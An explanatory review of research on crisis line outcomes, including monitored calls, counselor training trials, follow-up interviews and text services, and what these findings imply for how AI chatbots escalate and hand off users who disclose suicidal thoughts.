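# What crisis line outcome research implies for AI escalation and handoff

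## How crisis lines work and how their results are measured

A crisis line is a phone, chat or text service on which trained staff or volunteers help people in acute distress, many of them thinking about suicide. Most are free and anonymous, and many run day and night. In the United States, the number 988 connects people to the 988 Lifeline, a network of over 200 crisis centers that was called the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline until 2022. Researchers have studied such services for decades by listening in on calls, phoning callers back weeks later and searching death records.

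People in suicidal crisis also write to AI chatbots, which usually answer with the number of a crisis line. Whether this helps depends partly on the chatbot and partly on factors that crisis line researchers have already studied, such as what calms a person in crisis and who uses a number they are given.

### A crisis call from start to finish

Madelyn Gould, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, began evaluating US hotlines in 2001, when they had a poor reputation among mental health professionals. She described what happens on a call in a 2020 CUIMC Newsroom interview, *Columbia Suicide Research Culminates in New National Hotline Number*. The counselor begins by making contact. They listen more than they talk, try to learn what in the caller's life brought on the crisis, and want the caller to feel understood, much as a therapist would in a first session.

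During this conversation, the counselor assesses suicide risk by asking whether the caller is thinking of suicide now, how far any plans have gone, and whether the caller is alone, drunk, or within reach of the means. Gould's other research indicates that such questions do not put the idea of suicide into people's heads, which is a common worry. The answers matter because some callers are in great danger. In Gould's first evaluation, which covered about 3,000 callers, 8% of the seriously suicidal callers were in the middle of an attempt and 58% had made one before. A person is at *imminent risk* when a counselor judges that they may attempt suicide very soon unless somebody intervenes.

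When a caller admits to suicidal thoughts, the counselor and caller first work out together what the problem is and what to do next, which researchers call *collaborative problem solving*. They may discuss what got the caller through the last crisis or, if there wasn't one, whether a friend or relative could help. They may also make a *safety plan*, a written or spoken list of warning signs, coping steps and contacts for the next crisis. *Emergency dispatch*, which crisis lines often call active rescue, means sending police or an ambulance, with or without the person's consent. According to *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026), phone and text services typically use it only when harm is imminent or under way and the counselor and the person in crisis cannot agree on a less invasive plan. Gould estimated that counselors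 can steady perhaps 60% of imminent-risk callers without it.

Gould calls the hotline a gateway to treatment, so the counselor often ends the conversation with a *referral*, advice to use a named service, which the caller must then contact. A referral is *cold* if the caller gets no help in making contact; the clearest example is a hotline number on a screen. In a *warm transfer*, the first helper stays until the next one has taken over. *Follow-through* means the person contacts or uses the service. Some lines also make a *follow-up contact* by phone, message or letter in the days or weeks afterwards. US centers got federal money for follow-up calls after Gould's first evaluation showed that suicidal thoughts often came back within weeks and that few callers had followed through on their referrals.

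### Four kinds of outcome

Whether a crisis line appears to work depends on when researchers measure the outcome, because a caller may be calmer at the end of a call and in danger again a month later. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020) reviewed 33 studies. In about half of them, researchers measured only what happened during the contact. In the rest, they measured outcomes between one week and four years later.

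**Change during the call** is the easiest outcome to observe. In *silent monitoring*, a researcher listens to a live call unnoticed and rates what the counselor and caller do. Mishara and colleagues used this method on 1,431 US calls in 2003 and 2004, and their monitors' ratings agreed closely. In two calls, the research team had to start an emergency rescue itself because the counselor had not. Monitors who agree could still be wrong, because they have to guess the caller's state of mind from what they hear. They also hear how warm the counselor is, which can easily influence how they rate the caller. One remedy is to work from recordings. In a later study of the Veterans Crisis Line, independent coders rated the opening and closing segments of 647 recorded calls.

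The other way is to ask callers for *before-and-after ratings*. A Belgian helpline did this with an automated survey, and a Lebanese one collected distress ratings at the start and end of 4,657 calls. Researchers then don't have to guess what callers feel, but they miss anyone who hangs up early or declines to answer, and these may well be the people whom the call helped least. Routine records are also incomplete. When Mokkenstorm and colleagues analyzed 526 Dutch crisis chats, data on change in suicidal ambivalence were missing for 64% of them. Many records also come from the counselors, who are therefore assessing their own work.

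**The caller's own later report** comes from follow-up interviews, which are hard to arrange when the service is anonymous and has no name to look up. Kalafat and colleagues, who interviewed hotline callers an average of 13 days after the call, reached about half of the 1,617 in their sample, which is good for this field. Those they reached had been more overwhelmed at the time of the call and had received more referrals than those they missed. In a Quebec study, the one-week follow-up covered 8.7% of the original sample. Answers also depend on callers' memory and their wish to be polite to people who tried to help, and callers who have since died cannot be interviewed.

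**Use of services** can also be measured through interviews, or through linked health records, which don't depend on anyone's memory. Britton and colleagues matched calls to the Veterans Crisis Line in 2010 with medical records from the veterans' health system and traced 13,444 callers for 180 days after a referral. This method works only for callers who can be identified and whose health system keeps the records, and it doesn't establish why a caller made a visit. Of these veterans, 91% had already used the system in the previous five years, and some would have come in that week without calling.

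**Attempts and deaths** are the outcomes suicide prevention ultimately aims to reduce, and researchers have measured deaths least often. In Hong Kong, Chan and colleagues used identity card numbers to match older users of a telephone helpline with coroner's records. Among men, the suicide rate was 86.3 per 100,000 for users and 32.6 for the older population at large; among women, it was 42.8 and 16.7. The difference is far more likely to arise because people at high risk use helplines than because the helpline increases risk, and Hoffberg and colleagues read the result this way too. Suicides are also rare enough that a benefit would be hard to detect. At the men's rate, a group of 10,000 users would contain about nine suicides, so even a halving of the risk would be hard to distinguish from chance.

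### The missing comparison group

None of these measures shows what would have happened without the call. Researchers usually estimate that by randomly assigning some people to a service and others to nothing, then comparing the two groups, but they almost never do this with crisis callers. Turning away someone who may be about to die for the sake of a control group is indefensible, and it would hardly work anyway, since the caller could dial again or try another line.

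Without a control group, it is hard to tell how much a call helped. People tend to call when they feel worst, and very intense distress usually eases somewhat by itself. A drop in distress over a thirty-minute call therefore combines the effect of the counselor with the effect of time passing. Comparing calls with one another does not fully solve this. If callers improve more with warm counselors, the warmth may have helped them, or counselors may have found it easier to be warm to callers who were already calming down.

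Researchers can randomize parts of a crisis line's service other than the call itself, such as counselor training. Gould and colleagues randomized the order in which centers in the national network received a course in suicide intervention skills, and silent monitors rated 1,507 calls in 2008 and 2009. Callers who reached a trained counselor had 1.74 times the odds of seeming less suicidal by the end of the call. This is good evidence that what counselors do makes a difference. The trial can't show whether a call to an untrained counselor is better than no call, because every caller spoke to someone.

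### Two reviews

Hoffberg and colleagues searched for studies published between 1990 and May 2018 and found the evidence weak. They rated about 80% of the studies at high risk of bias, five at moderate risk and one at low risk. Many of the researchers had excluded callers at imminent risk, the people crisis lines mainly exist to help. The studies' outcomes and scales differed so much that the reviewers did not try to pool the results.

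The reviewers graded each study on two scales, one from Oxford and one for risk of bias. Both were needed because the Oxford scale depends largely on study design and gives a randomized trial the top mark even if it was carried out badly. Only two of the studies were randomized. Gould's training trial was at moderate risk of bias. The other, by Mishara and colleagues, compared four programs for relatives and friends of suicidal men. It got the top Oxford mark even though one arm collapsed for lack of participants and the reported numbers did not add up. The only study at low risk of bias was the Hong Kong one, which had no random assignment and could not show whether the helpline saved anyone. The reviewers concluded that high-quality evidence of effectiveness was lacking, but that the findings, taken together, gave initial support to the lines, mostly for changes during the call and shortly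 after it.

Spahn and colleagues reviewed research up to September 2025 on services that adults with suicidal thoughts can use without a referral, a fee or a long wait. Their scoping review, which maps the existing research, includes 24 studies, nine of them on phone lines and seven on text-based help. The text studies are the main addition, since Hoffberg and colleagues had found only three with outcomes for chat and none for text messaging. Spahn and colleagues see a benefit in all nine phone studies, and distress also fell in the text-based services where users wrote to a counselor. The exception was a moderated Dutch forum where suicidal people wrote to each other. There, 35% of users felt better, 12% felt worse, and the rest noticed no change.

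Spahn and colleagues call the evidence for phone and text lines robust, but this does little to reverse the earlier verdict, because they did not formally grade study quality and the two reviews share several studies, including the training trial. The many before-and-after studies agree on the direction of change, which is reassuring, but none has a comparison group, and more studies of the same kind would not fix that. The studies that the review labels as randomized trials tested websites, articles and on-screen messages rather than conversations with a counselor. The literature has the least evidence on what happens to people after the conversation ends. Only three of the 24 studies measured referral to further help, and evidence on longer-term effects is missing.

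### Where chatbots come in

The most widely used figure on suicidal conversations with chatbots comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated that in a given week 0.15% of ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) put that at over 1.35 million people a week, based on 900 million users. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* reports more than 1 billion weekly users, which would raise the number to over 1.5 million if the share has not changed since 2025.

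These are rough numbers for one product. OpenAI warns that with events this rare, small changes in method shift the result a good deal, and that a detector sensitive enough to be useful will also flag harmless conversations. Definitions also matter a great deal. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations. The share was 0.21% when they counted only real people explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem, and 4.90% when they counted any conversation that touched on mental health. Suicide is a narrower topic, but estimates of how often it comes up also depend on the definition.

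Some of these people already have human help. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 202 adults who had recently struggled with their mental health and had turned to AI for support. Most were already in clinical care, and the reason they gave most often for turning to AI was that they did not want to burden others. This is a problem for any chatbot that only directs users to other people. It affects both *escalation*, the chatbot's move from ordinary conversation to a crisis response, and *handoff*, everything the chatbot does to get a person from itself to a human helper. The more severe respondents' condition was, the less they wanted the chatbot to escalate.

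*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, run in September 2026. Each conversation opened with a disclosure of suicidal thoughts. In 99.7% of them, the first reply recommended outside help, and nearly all of these referrals named a specific resource, such as a crisis line. About 73% of first replies also asked whether the user was safe. The researchers accessed the models directly, without the extra instructions and safety layers that a consumer app may add, so app users may see different replies. The standard reply was what crisis lines call a cold referral, usually with a question about safety. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that this isn't enough, because someone who intends to die needs to be connected to a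 person who is trained in risk assessment and has the means to get them into care.

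## Monitored calls: what counselors did when callers' distress fell

The psychologist Brian Mishara and colleagues wanted to know which counselor behaviors were associated with callers calming down. They analyzed the 1,431 crisis calls among 2,611 calls to 14 US helplines that answered 1-800-SUICIDE.

### How monitors scored a call

For *Comparing models of helper behavior to actual practice in telephone crisis intervention* (2007), Mishara, Chagnon and Daigle first drew up a description of good counseling from earlier literature and surveys of crisis centers, so that they could compare the calls with it. Two models, collaborative problem solving and *active listening*, matched what they heard in the calls. In active listening, the counselor encourages the caller to talk and reflects back what they say and feel.

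During each call, monitors rated what the counselor did and how the caller seemed at the beginning and the end, for example how confused or helpless. They also filled in the Crisis Call Outcome Rating Scale, which scores the caller's reactions. The researchers then used factor analysis, which finds behaviors that tend to occur in the same calls, to combine single behaviors into a few scales. According to the Lifeline Research Foundation's *Summary of Research and Evaluation of Crisis Helplines* (2013), the "supportive approach and good contact" scale included validating the caller's feelings, giving moral support, reframing the problem, talking about one's own experiences and offering to call back. Collaborative problem solving and active listening had their own scales, and monitors rated empathy and respect separately.

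### What went with improvement

*Establishing Standards for the Assessment of Suicide Risk Among Callers* (Joiner, Kalafat and colleagues, 2007) reports that monitors judged 52.3% of callers to be less confused and more decided about their next steps by the end of the call, 48.7% to be less helpless and 40% to be more hopeful. About one caller in ten became sadder, more apprehensive or more confused. So on any one of these scales, roughly four or five callers in ten showed no change that a listener could detect.

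Callers did better when the counselor showed empathy and respect, took a supportive approach with good contact, or worked with them to solve problems. The supportive approach had the strongest link to better outcomes. Hoffberg and colleagues add that callers hung up less often on these counselors. They report the links as p-values, all below 0.001, which makes chance an unlikely explanation but doesn't show how strong the links are. In a sample of 1,431 calls, a correlation of only 0.09 would meet that threshold.

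Active listening was the exception, in that callers cried more when counselors did more of it but did not improve more. One possible reason is that listening by itself gives the caller nothing to do next, whereas the most common improvement was being more decided about next steps. The ratings may also miss some of the benefit of listening, since a caller who finally cries about what happened may sound worse at the end of the call but feel better the next morning. Or counselors may fall back on listening when a caller rejects every suggestion, in which case active listening would be more common in the hardest calls. The study can't separate these explanations. It gives no reason to listen less, since a counselor has to hear what a problem is before helping someone solve it. Monitors also judged the best calls to be those that combined directive and non-directive help in proportions that suited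 the caller.

### Directive and non-directive calls in Quebec

Ten years earlier, Mishara and Daigle (1997) reached what looks like the opposite result in *Effects of Different Telephone Intervention Styles with Suicidal Callers*. They studied 617 calls from 263 suicidal callers to two centers, in Montreal and Sherbrooke. The 110 volunteers who answered had at least 32 hours of training, but nobody had taught them a particular style, and the Montreal center was debating whether to start. Observers sorted the volunteers' 66,953 responses into 20 categories, and two observers coding the same call agreed 86% of the time. Expressions of acceptance made up 34% of the average call, questions 26%, and information, suggestions and advice 15%.

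Mishara and Daigle then used cluster analysis to sort the calls into two groups with similar mixes of responses. They named the first group, of 391 calls, *Rogerian*, after the psychotherapist Carl Rogers, whose method is to accept and encourage people rather than steer them. In the other 226 calls, which they named *directive*, volunteers asked more questions and gave more advice. Both centers tried to end each call with a *contract*, in which the caller agreed not to attempt suicide and to take certain steps afterwards.

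| Outcome of the call | Rogerian style | Directive style |
|---|---|---|
| Caller seemed less depressed | 16% | 10% |
| Suicidal urgency fell | 28% | 25% |
| Caller agreed to a contract | 72% | 61% |
| Caller hung up early | 11% | 20% |

The difference in urgency could easily be chance. The average difference in depression is better supported but small, at about a quarter of a standard deviation. In both groups the usual result was no change. Across all the calls, depression eased in 14%, stayed the same in 85% and deepened in three calls. Urgency, which the volunteers themselves rated, fell in 27% of calls and rose in two calls.

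A Rogerian style went with better results in Quebec, but active listening, which also comes from Rogers, did not in the United States. Much of this apparent conflict comes from the labels. Reflecting back what the caller says is a core technique of active listening, but in Quebec it was more common in the directive calls. The Rogerian calls stood out for acceptance and approval, which are closer to the supportive approach that did well in the US study. Even in the most Rogerian calls, volunteers assessed the risk and proposed a contract, and Mishara and Daigle warn against using their results to argue for dropping directive questions.

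The style also mattered less for the quarter of callers whom the centers called chronic, people with recurring problems who had phoned often over a long time. More Rogerian responses went with a larger drop in depression for both chronic and other callers, but with lower urgency and more contracts only among the others. Mishara and Daigle suggest that one conversation is unlikely to settle a problem that has lasted for years.

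A later study of 1,206 calls to Quebec centers, summarized by Hoffberg and colleagues, again found no change in most callers. Suicidal urgency stayed the same in 76% of calls, fell in 16% and rose in 7.8%. Whether the counselor was paid made no difference, but experience seemed to matter. Urgency rose in 5.4% of calls to counselors with at least 140 hours on the phones and in 12.2% of calls to those with less. In the 1997 study, however, the volunteers' hours of experience had no clear relationship with any outcome.

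### Easier callers or better counselors?

All of these links could have arisen because counselors did better with callers who were already calming down, rather than because good counseling calmed the callers.

The Quebec study shows how this could happen. Volunteers at suicide prevention centers learn to be very directive with callers in immediate danger, so the directive calls may have gone worse because they included people in a worse state. Hang-ups could also make the directive style look less effective than it is. When a caller hangs up after two minutes, the volunteer has had time for little more than opening questions, so the call will look directive even if the volunteer would have become more accepting later. Mishara and Daigle repeated their analysis without the calls of a minute or less and got basically the same two groups, but this excluded only the shortest calls. The person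 who coded the volunteer's style also judged whether the caller sounded less depressed, so a pleasant conversation could have raised both ratings.

Some evidence suggests that differences between callers don't fully explain the link between Rogerian responses and lower depression. The link held among both chronic callers and other callers, so it does not come from a difference between those two groups. It could still come from differences among callers within each group.

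A cleaner check comes from an experiment in which 40 experienced telephone counselors each took a call from the same person, who played a client from a script. The client found seven counselors extremely helpful and nine notably less so, a gap that differences between callers cannot explain. The more helpful counselors talked more, gave the conversation a structure, explored every side of the problem, and dealt with practical concerns as well as feelings. This fits the finding that listening alone is not enough. But these judgments came from one person playing a part, who judged helpfulness rather than distress.

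### A trial that randomized training

Stronger evidence comes from a randomized trial of Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training (ASIST) by Gould and colleagues. According to the grant record on Grantome, a database of research funding, Gould and colleagues randomly assigned 18 centers to three training sessions over two years, with six centers in each session. Centers still waiting for their session served as the comparison group. The published analysis covers 17 centers, as Jaycox, Ramchand and colleagues note in *RAND's Silent Monitoring Protocol for Assessing Suicide Crisis Line Call Content*.

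This design guards against the possibility that trained centers simply got easier callers. Callers to a national number don't know whether the center that answers has been trained yet, and the centers were trained in random order, so trained centers should not systematically get easier callers. With 17 centers, chance could still produce an uneven mix. But because the training came in stages, most centers contributed calls from before and after it, so stable differences between centers matter less.

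Callers improved more with ASIST-trained counselors on four of the seven outcomes that the monitors rated. The largest difference was in seeming less suicidal, with an odds ratio of 1.74. If 40 in 100 callers had improved on this outcome with untrained counselors, that ratio would mean about 54 in 100 improved with trained ones. The other odds ratios were 1.46 for seeming less overwhelmed, 1.35 for more hopeful and 1.31 for less depressed. The last two are less certain because their confidence intervals start at 1.04 and 1.01, just above 1, which would mean no effect.

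The course changed the counselors' own behavior less than one might expect. Jaycox and colleagues count differences on six of 23 measures. Trained counselors kept callers on the phone longer, which was one of the six. SPRC's *ASIST's Impact on Crisis Center Counselors* reports that they also talked more about reasons for living, mixed feelings about dying, and friends or relatives who might help. The odds ratio for reasons for living was 1.46. But according to a summary by the State of Oregon (2014), trained counselors were no more likely than others to establish rapport, show empathy or let callers talk about their feelings.

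The trial therefore supports the earlier studies less directly than it first appears to. It shows that a course for counselors can make callers seem less suicidal by the end of the call. It does not show that empathy has this effect, because the course did not increase empathy. The counselor behaviors that did change were all correlated with better outcomes for callers, but this is again only a correlation. Some of the benefit might come from the longer calls, which leave more time for distress to ease by itself. The most useful hint for crisis lines is that callers can do better without counselors becoming warmer, and that talking about what keeps a person alive and who could be with them may be enough. This may also be useful for chatbots, though no caller in the trial spoke to one.

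The effect did not depend on how long ago a center had received its training, so it showed no sign of fading. The figures apply to an older version of the course. LivingWorks, which sells ASIST, says the newer version was designed to make the improvements the trial suggested were needed.

### The questions counselors did not ask

ASIST training also did not lead counselors to ask more often about suicide plans, preparations, intent or earlier attempts, and counselors with and without the training left these questions out too often.

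In 723 of the 1,431 crisis calls that Mishara and colleagues studied, just over half, the counselor did not ask about suicidal thoughts. Joiner and colleagues report that among 474 callers who had been asked about suicide or had brought it up themselves, 46% were not asked about means. In 159 calls, the counselor knew that the caller was considering suicide and had settled on a method, yet only 30 of these callers were asked whether an attempt was already under way. Counselors asked only 104 callers about previous attempts. In four calls, the counselor told the caller to go ahead and die. The researchers judged that 15.6% of all the calls fell below a minimum standard, for instance because the counselor showed no empathy or respect.

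Counselors may miss suicidal thoughts if they don't ask about suicide, which can understandably seem out of place in a call about a divorce or a debt. When researchers reinterviewed 801 callers whom centers had classed as not suicidal, 52 said they had been having suicidal thoughts when they called, and 27 of these said they had told the counselor. Studies have found similar omissions among mental health professionals and family doctors.

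The Lifeline's expert committee responded by making risk assessment its first priority. Its standards, which centers had to adopt by September 2007, cover four areas: the desire to die, the intent to act, the capability to do so, and buffers such as social ties or plans for the future. The wish to die is common among people who call hotlines and is by itself a poor indicator of immediate danger, so a counselor who hears it should also explore capability and intent. Counselors should ask every caller, at a minimum, whether they are thinking of suicide now, whether they have thought of it in the past two months, and whether they have ever attempted it.

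Callers in the ASIST trial improved even though counselors did not ask more of these questions. Counselors ask them to find out who needs a safety plan or an ambulance, not to calm the caller. A caller can sound much calmer after a good conversation without the counselor ever finding out about the danger they are in.

### How much centers differ

Ramchand, Jaycox and colleagues (2016), in *Characteristics and Proximal Outcomes of Calls Made to Suicide Crisis Hotlines*, monitored 241 calls to ten Californian centers in the spring and summer of 2014. Some of the centers belonged to the Lifeline network and had been subject to its standards for years. Counselors there asked about suicidal thoughts and past attempts more often than those at the other centers. They asked 77% of callers about current suicidal thoughts, compared with 52% at the other centers, and 31% about recent thoughts, compared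 with 16%. But they still asked only 27% about past attempts, compared with 10%.

Distress fell in 43% of calls on average, and individual centers ranged from 28% to 64%. This range may not reflect differences in quality, because each center had only about 24 calls. If ten centers were all equally good, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 30 percentage points between the best and the worst, and the actual gap was 36. The US study by Mishara and colleagues is better evidence that centers differ, because it had around a hundred crisis calls per center and still found more variation in caller outcomes than chance would readily produce.

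Chance is less likely to explain the difference in who was calling. The share of callers at risk of suicide ranged from 3% at one Californian center to 57% at another, even though callers' backgrounds and problems were similar across centers. Centers with more at-risk callers have a harder job, so ranking centers by average improvement would partly rank them by the type of caller they get.

The monitors' reliability is a further limit. Before the study, two of them scored the same 18 calls. Jaycox and colleagues report their agreement as intraclass correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none beyond chance. Agreement on the caller's distress was high, at 0.92 for the start of the call and 0.79 for the end. Agreement on the counselor's behavior was much lower, at 0.56 for empathy, 0.46 for collaborative problem solving and 0.37 for respect. The team revised its instructions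 afterwards, but two careful listeners could still disagree about whether a counselor had been respectful on the same call. This makes any link between respect and outcomes harder to measure, and it makes a counselor's score of little use if it is based on only a few calls.

Comparing groups of centers is safer than ranking single ones. The odds of becoming less distressed were 2.72 times as high for callers to Lifeline centers as for callers to the other centers. Callers generally don't choose which center answers, so Ramchand and colleagues conclude that centers should monitor their calls continuously to even out the quality. It is less clear whether joining the Lifeline network would improve a center, because membership wasn't assigned at random and member centers may already have had better training, more staff or an easier mix of callers.

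## What callers, chatters and texters reported afterwards

In *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025) interviewed 437 adults some days after they had called the Lifeline while suicidal, to learn what they thought of the call.

### Interviews with suicidal callers

The team picked 12 centers to represent the network by size and region. On selected shifts between April 2020 and August 2021, counselors there asked suicidal callers at the end of the crisis call whether a researcher could contact them. Of the 1,169 callers they asked, 900 agreed. The researchers selected 642 of these, dropped 22 who were ineligible, and interviewed 437 of the remaining 620, or about 70%. The interviews took place an average of 13 days after the call, with a range of 2 to 97 days. The interviewers did not work for the crisis centers, and each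 caller received $50.

Many of these callers had been in serious danger. Just over half had attempted suicide before, and about 42% said that when they called, they wanted to die more than to live. Under half were seeing a mental health professional.

Nearly all callers (97.7%) said the call had helped, with 71.7% answering "a lot" and 26.0% "a little". Three said it had made things a little worse. Most callers (88.1%) also said the call had stopped them from killing themselves, with 69.6% answering "a lot" and 18.5% "a little". Most of the others said the question didn't apply because they had not been at risk of acting on their thoughts, and only seven said the call had not stopped them at all. But 40.8% of callers had thought about killing themselves again since the call.

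Callers can't know what they would have done without the call, and many suicidal crises pass without an attempt, so the 88.1% is not a share of lives saved. In the same interviews, 48% of callers put themselves below "somewhat likely" to act on their suicidal thoughts at the time. Some of them must have said that the call stopped them from doing something they had thought they were unlikely to do. Their answers probably reflect how much the call meant to them as well as any attempt it prevented.

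The share of callers who have suicidal thoughts again after the call has barely changed in nearly two decades. In Gould's 2007 study of suicidal callers, it was 43.2% by the follow-up. Those callers rated their hopelessness, psychological pain and intent to die at the beginning and end of the call, and all three fell. Over the next few weeks, hopelessness and pain kept falling, but intent to die did not. Intent to die at the end of the call was the best predictor of whether a caller would be suicidal weeks later.

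### What went with a helpful call

Callers also rated their counselor on 12 behaviors, from "not at all" to "a lot", and the researchers summed the ratings into three scales. The *engagement and connection* scale covers whether the counselor was welcoming, helped the caller explore their feelings, showed empathy, took time to listen, and did not seem distracted. *Collaborative problem solving* covers whether the counselor worked on the caller's situation with them, treated them as a partner, and left them feeling more capable. *Safety assessment and management* covers whether the counselor helped the caller talk about suicide, understood how much danger they were in, found things that would keep them safe, and helped them connect with their reasons for living.

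Callers gave very high ratings, with an average of 13.9 out of 15 for engagement. So few gave low engagement scores that the researchers merged scores from 0 to 12 into one level, which left four levels on that scale. The other two scales kept eight levels each.

The next table gives odds ratios, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets, for these scales and for three things that callers remembered either happening or not happening. Hardly anyone said the call had not helped, so the last two columns compare callers who answered "a lot" with those who answered "a little".

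| What the caller reported | Suicidal thoughts since the call | Call stopped them a lot | Call helped a lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement and connection, per point | 0.76 (0.64–0.91) | 1.64 (1.32–2.03) | 2.09 (1.68–2.53) |
| Collaborative problem solving, per point | 0.87 (0.79–0.95) | 1.48 (1.30–1.68) | 1.73 (1.52–1.98) |
| Safety assessment and management, per point | 0.87 (0.80–0.95) | 1.45 (1.29–1.63) | 1.55 (1.38–1.73) |
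| A plan for staying safe after the call | 0.89 (0.52–1.52) | 1.73 (0.89–3.33) | 1.99 (1.11–3.56) |
| A plan for a future crisis | 0.86 (0.54–1.36) | 1.79 (1.02–3.14) | 2.28 (1.37–3.79) |
| A mental health referral | 0.90 (0.60–1.35) | 1.08 (0.65–1.79) | 1.07 (0.67–1.70) |

An odds ratio multiplies the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a caller has a 50% chance of saying that the call helped a lot, the odds are 1. Each additional point for collaborative problem solving multiplies the odds by 1.73. With one more point, the chance becomes 1.73 divided by 2.73, or about 63%. With three more points instead of one, the odds are about 5.2 and the chance is about 84%. The link with suicidal thoughts is much weaker. Three more points for problem solving would lower a 50% chance of renewed suicidal thoughts to about 40%.

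Engagement has the largest odds ratios per point, but it doesn't necessarily matter most, because its scale has only three steps from bottom to top and the others have seven. Over its full range, the problem-solving scale is associated with a larger difference in how much the call helped than the engagement scale is. Callers who gave their counselor high marks on one scale also usually did so on the others.

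### Referrals and plans

About half of the callers remembered getting a referral for mental health services, sometimes back to a professional they were already seeing. These callers did no better than the rest on any of the three outcomes, while each of the behavior scales was linked to all three.

This contrast is less clear than it looks. Interviewers asked how well the counselor had listened or solved problems, but for referrals they asked only whether one had been made. Reading out a phone number would count the same as finding a clinic with an opening the next morning. A referral also helps only callers who use it. Gould and colleagues did not measure whether callers used the services, and 13 days after the call some may still have been waiting for an appointment. The confidence intervals are also wide enough to include a moderate benefit.

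Comparing referrals with plans is fairer, since callers answered yes or no about both. Of the callers with a plan for a future crisis, 76.6% said the call helped a lot, compared with 59.0% of those without one. Those with a plan were also more likely to say that the call had stopped them from killing themselves. Plans had no clear link with whether suicidal thoughts came back, which is unsurprising because a safety plan is meant for when they do. So a concrete plan worked out with the counselor was associated with a better opinion of the call, but a referral to another service was not.

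The interviews suggest that people are unlikely to find a chatbot's usual referral very helpful in itself, though this extrapolates from phone calls. Callers who got a referral had already spent time with a counselor, but a chatbot user who is given a hotline number will get the help that callers valued only if they use it.

### Would a grateful caller rate everything highly?

A grateful caller may remember the counselor as warm, attentive and skilled whatever the counselor did. This alone could produce the strong links between the behavior scales and how much the call helped. It could also explain part of the difference between the scales and referrals, since gratitude can inflate a rating of the counselor's empathy more easily than it can change a memory of getting a referral.

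Gould and colleagues accept that callers would naturally rate counselors well after a call they found helpful, but point out that those who gave high ratings also had fewer suicidal thoughts afterwards. The question about suicidal thoughts did not ask callers to judge the call, so politeness toward the counselor is a less likely explanation.

The reply is plausible but not conclusive. Someone who has had two good weeks may remember the call more kindly. Callers' condition before the call could also matter. Suicidal thoughts came back in 51.6% of those who had been extremely likely to act on them, compared with 27.9% of those who had not been at all likely to. They also came back in 50.3% of callers who were already in treatment and 32.6% of the others, probably because people in treatment tend to have longer-lasting problems. The researchers did not adjust for these differences when they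 tested the behavior scales. They argued that counselors try to change a caller's risk, so adjusting for it might remove part of the counselors' own effect. That argument is weaker for a factor like treatment, which began before the call. Some of the link could exist because callers with milder problems found it easier to connect with a counselor. However, callers in greater danger found the call just as helpful as others did, so there is no sign that they judged more harshly in general.

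The sample also leaves out the callers whose calls are most likely to go wrong. Counselors did not approach anyone who needed emergency services, and they couldn't ask people who had already hung up. They may also have favored callers whose conversations had gone well. Without a control group, the interviews cannot show how many callers would have felt better after two weeks anyway.

Researchers hear more complaints when they recruit callers in another way. For *Put your personality into the call* (2024), Trail, O'Gorman and colleagues interviewed 16 Australian men who had used a helpline. The men were recruited through an advertisement, so they could take part even if their calls had ended badly. One man was so sure the counselor was reading from a script that he joked about having it emailed to him. Another, who had mentioned suicidal thoughts, was frustrated that the counselor recommended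 an ambulance before finding out what was wrong. A third felt that the counselor might as well have been taking a grocery order and said he would not call again. Sixteen volunteers can't show how common such calls are, but a chatbot could easily make the same mistakes of relying on standard phrases and moving too quickly to emergency help.

### Chat and text services

Text and chat crisis services are the closest human counterpart of a chatbot, because the person hears no voice and can leave at any moment without explaining why. Crisis Text Line is the largest US provider of crisis counseling by text message. Its volunteers take 30 hours of online training and work under the supervision of paid mental health professionals. In *Crisis text-line interventions*, Gould, Pisani and colleagues (2022) analyzed surveys that 85,877 of its users filled in right after a conversation. They modeled the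 study on Gould's 2021 study of Lifeline Crisis Chat, the Lifeline's online chat service. That earlier study used 13,130 pairs of surveys from before and after a chat.

| | Lifeline Crisis Chat | Crisis Text Line |
|---|---|---|
| Users who were suicidal | almost 84% | 23% |
| Found the conversation helpful | 66.8% | 86.5% |
| More hopeful | 31.5% | 37.8% |
| Less depressed | 26.8% | 27.6% |
| Less overwhelmed | 37.5% | 39.5% |
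| Less suicidal (suicidal users only) | 45% | 46.1% |

Part of the gap between the 86.5% of texters who found the conversation helpful and the 46.1% of suicidal texters who felt less suicidal comes from how the percentages were calculated. The sample includes only texters who answered the question about helpfulness, but nearly a quarter skipped the later questions and still count in the percentages. Among suicidal texters who did answer, about 60% felt less suicidal, 33% felt the same and 7% felt more suicidal. *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved by Training* (Janssen, van Raak and colleagues, 2022) reports that 12% of chatters felt more suicidal after a Lifeline chat, compared with 5% of all suicidal texters in the texting study.

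Only 22.5% of eligible texters answered the survey. Crisis Text Line does not send it to people who needed an emergency rescue, and the researchers received no data on conversations of fewer than ten messages, so people who gave up early are missing. The team compared respondents with non-respondents on 237 variables and gave more weight to respondents who resembled the people who hadn't answered. The weighting hardly changed the estimates of who was texting, but it can't correct for unrecorded differences, such as how satisfied people were. Crisis Text Line helped to fund the study and employed one of its authors.

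Crisis Text Line has since repeated the survey on a larger scale. *A Decade of Impact Report* (2023) covers more than 450,000 texters from 2016 to 2023, 87% of whom found the conversation helpful. The agreement with the earlier figure is reassuring, but if satisfied texters are more likely to respond, a larger sample will have the same bias.

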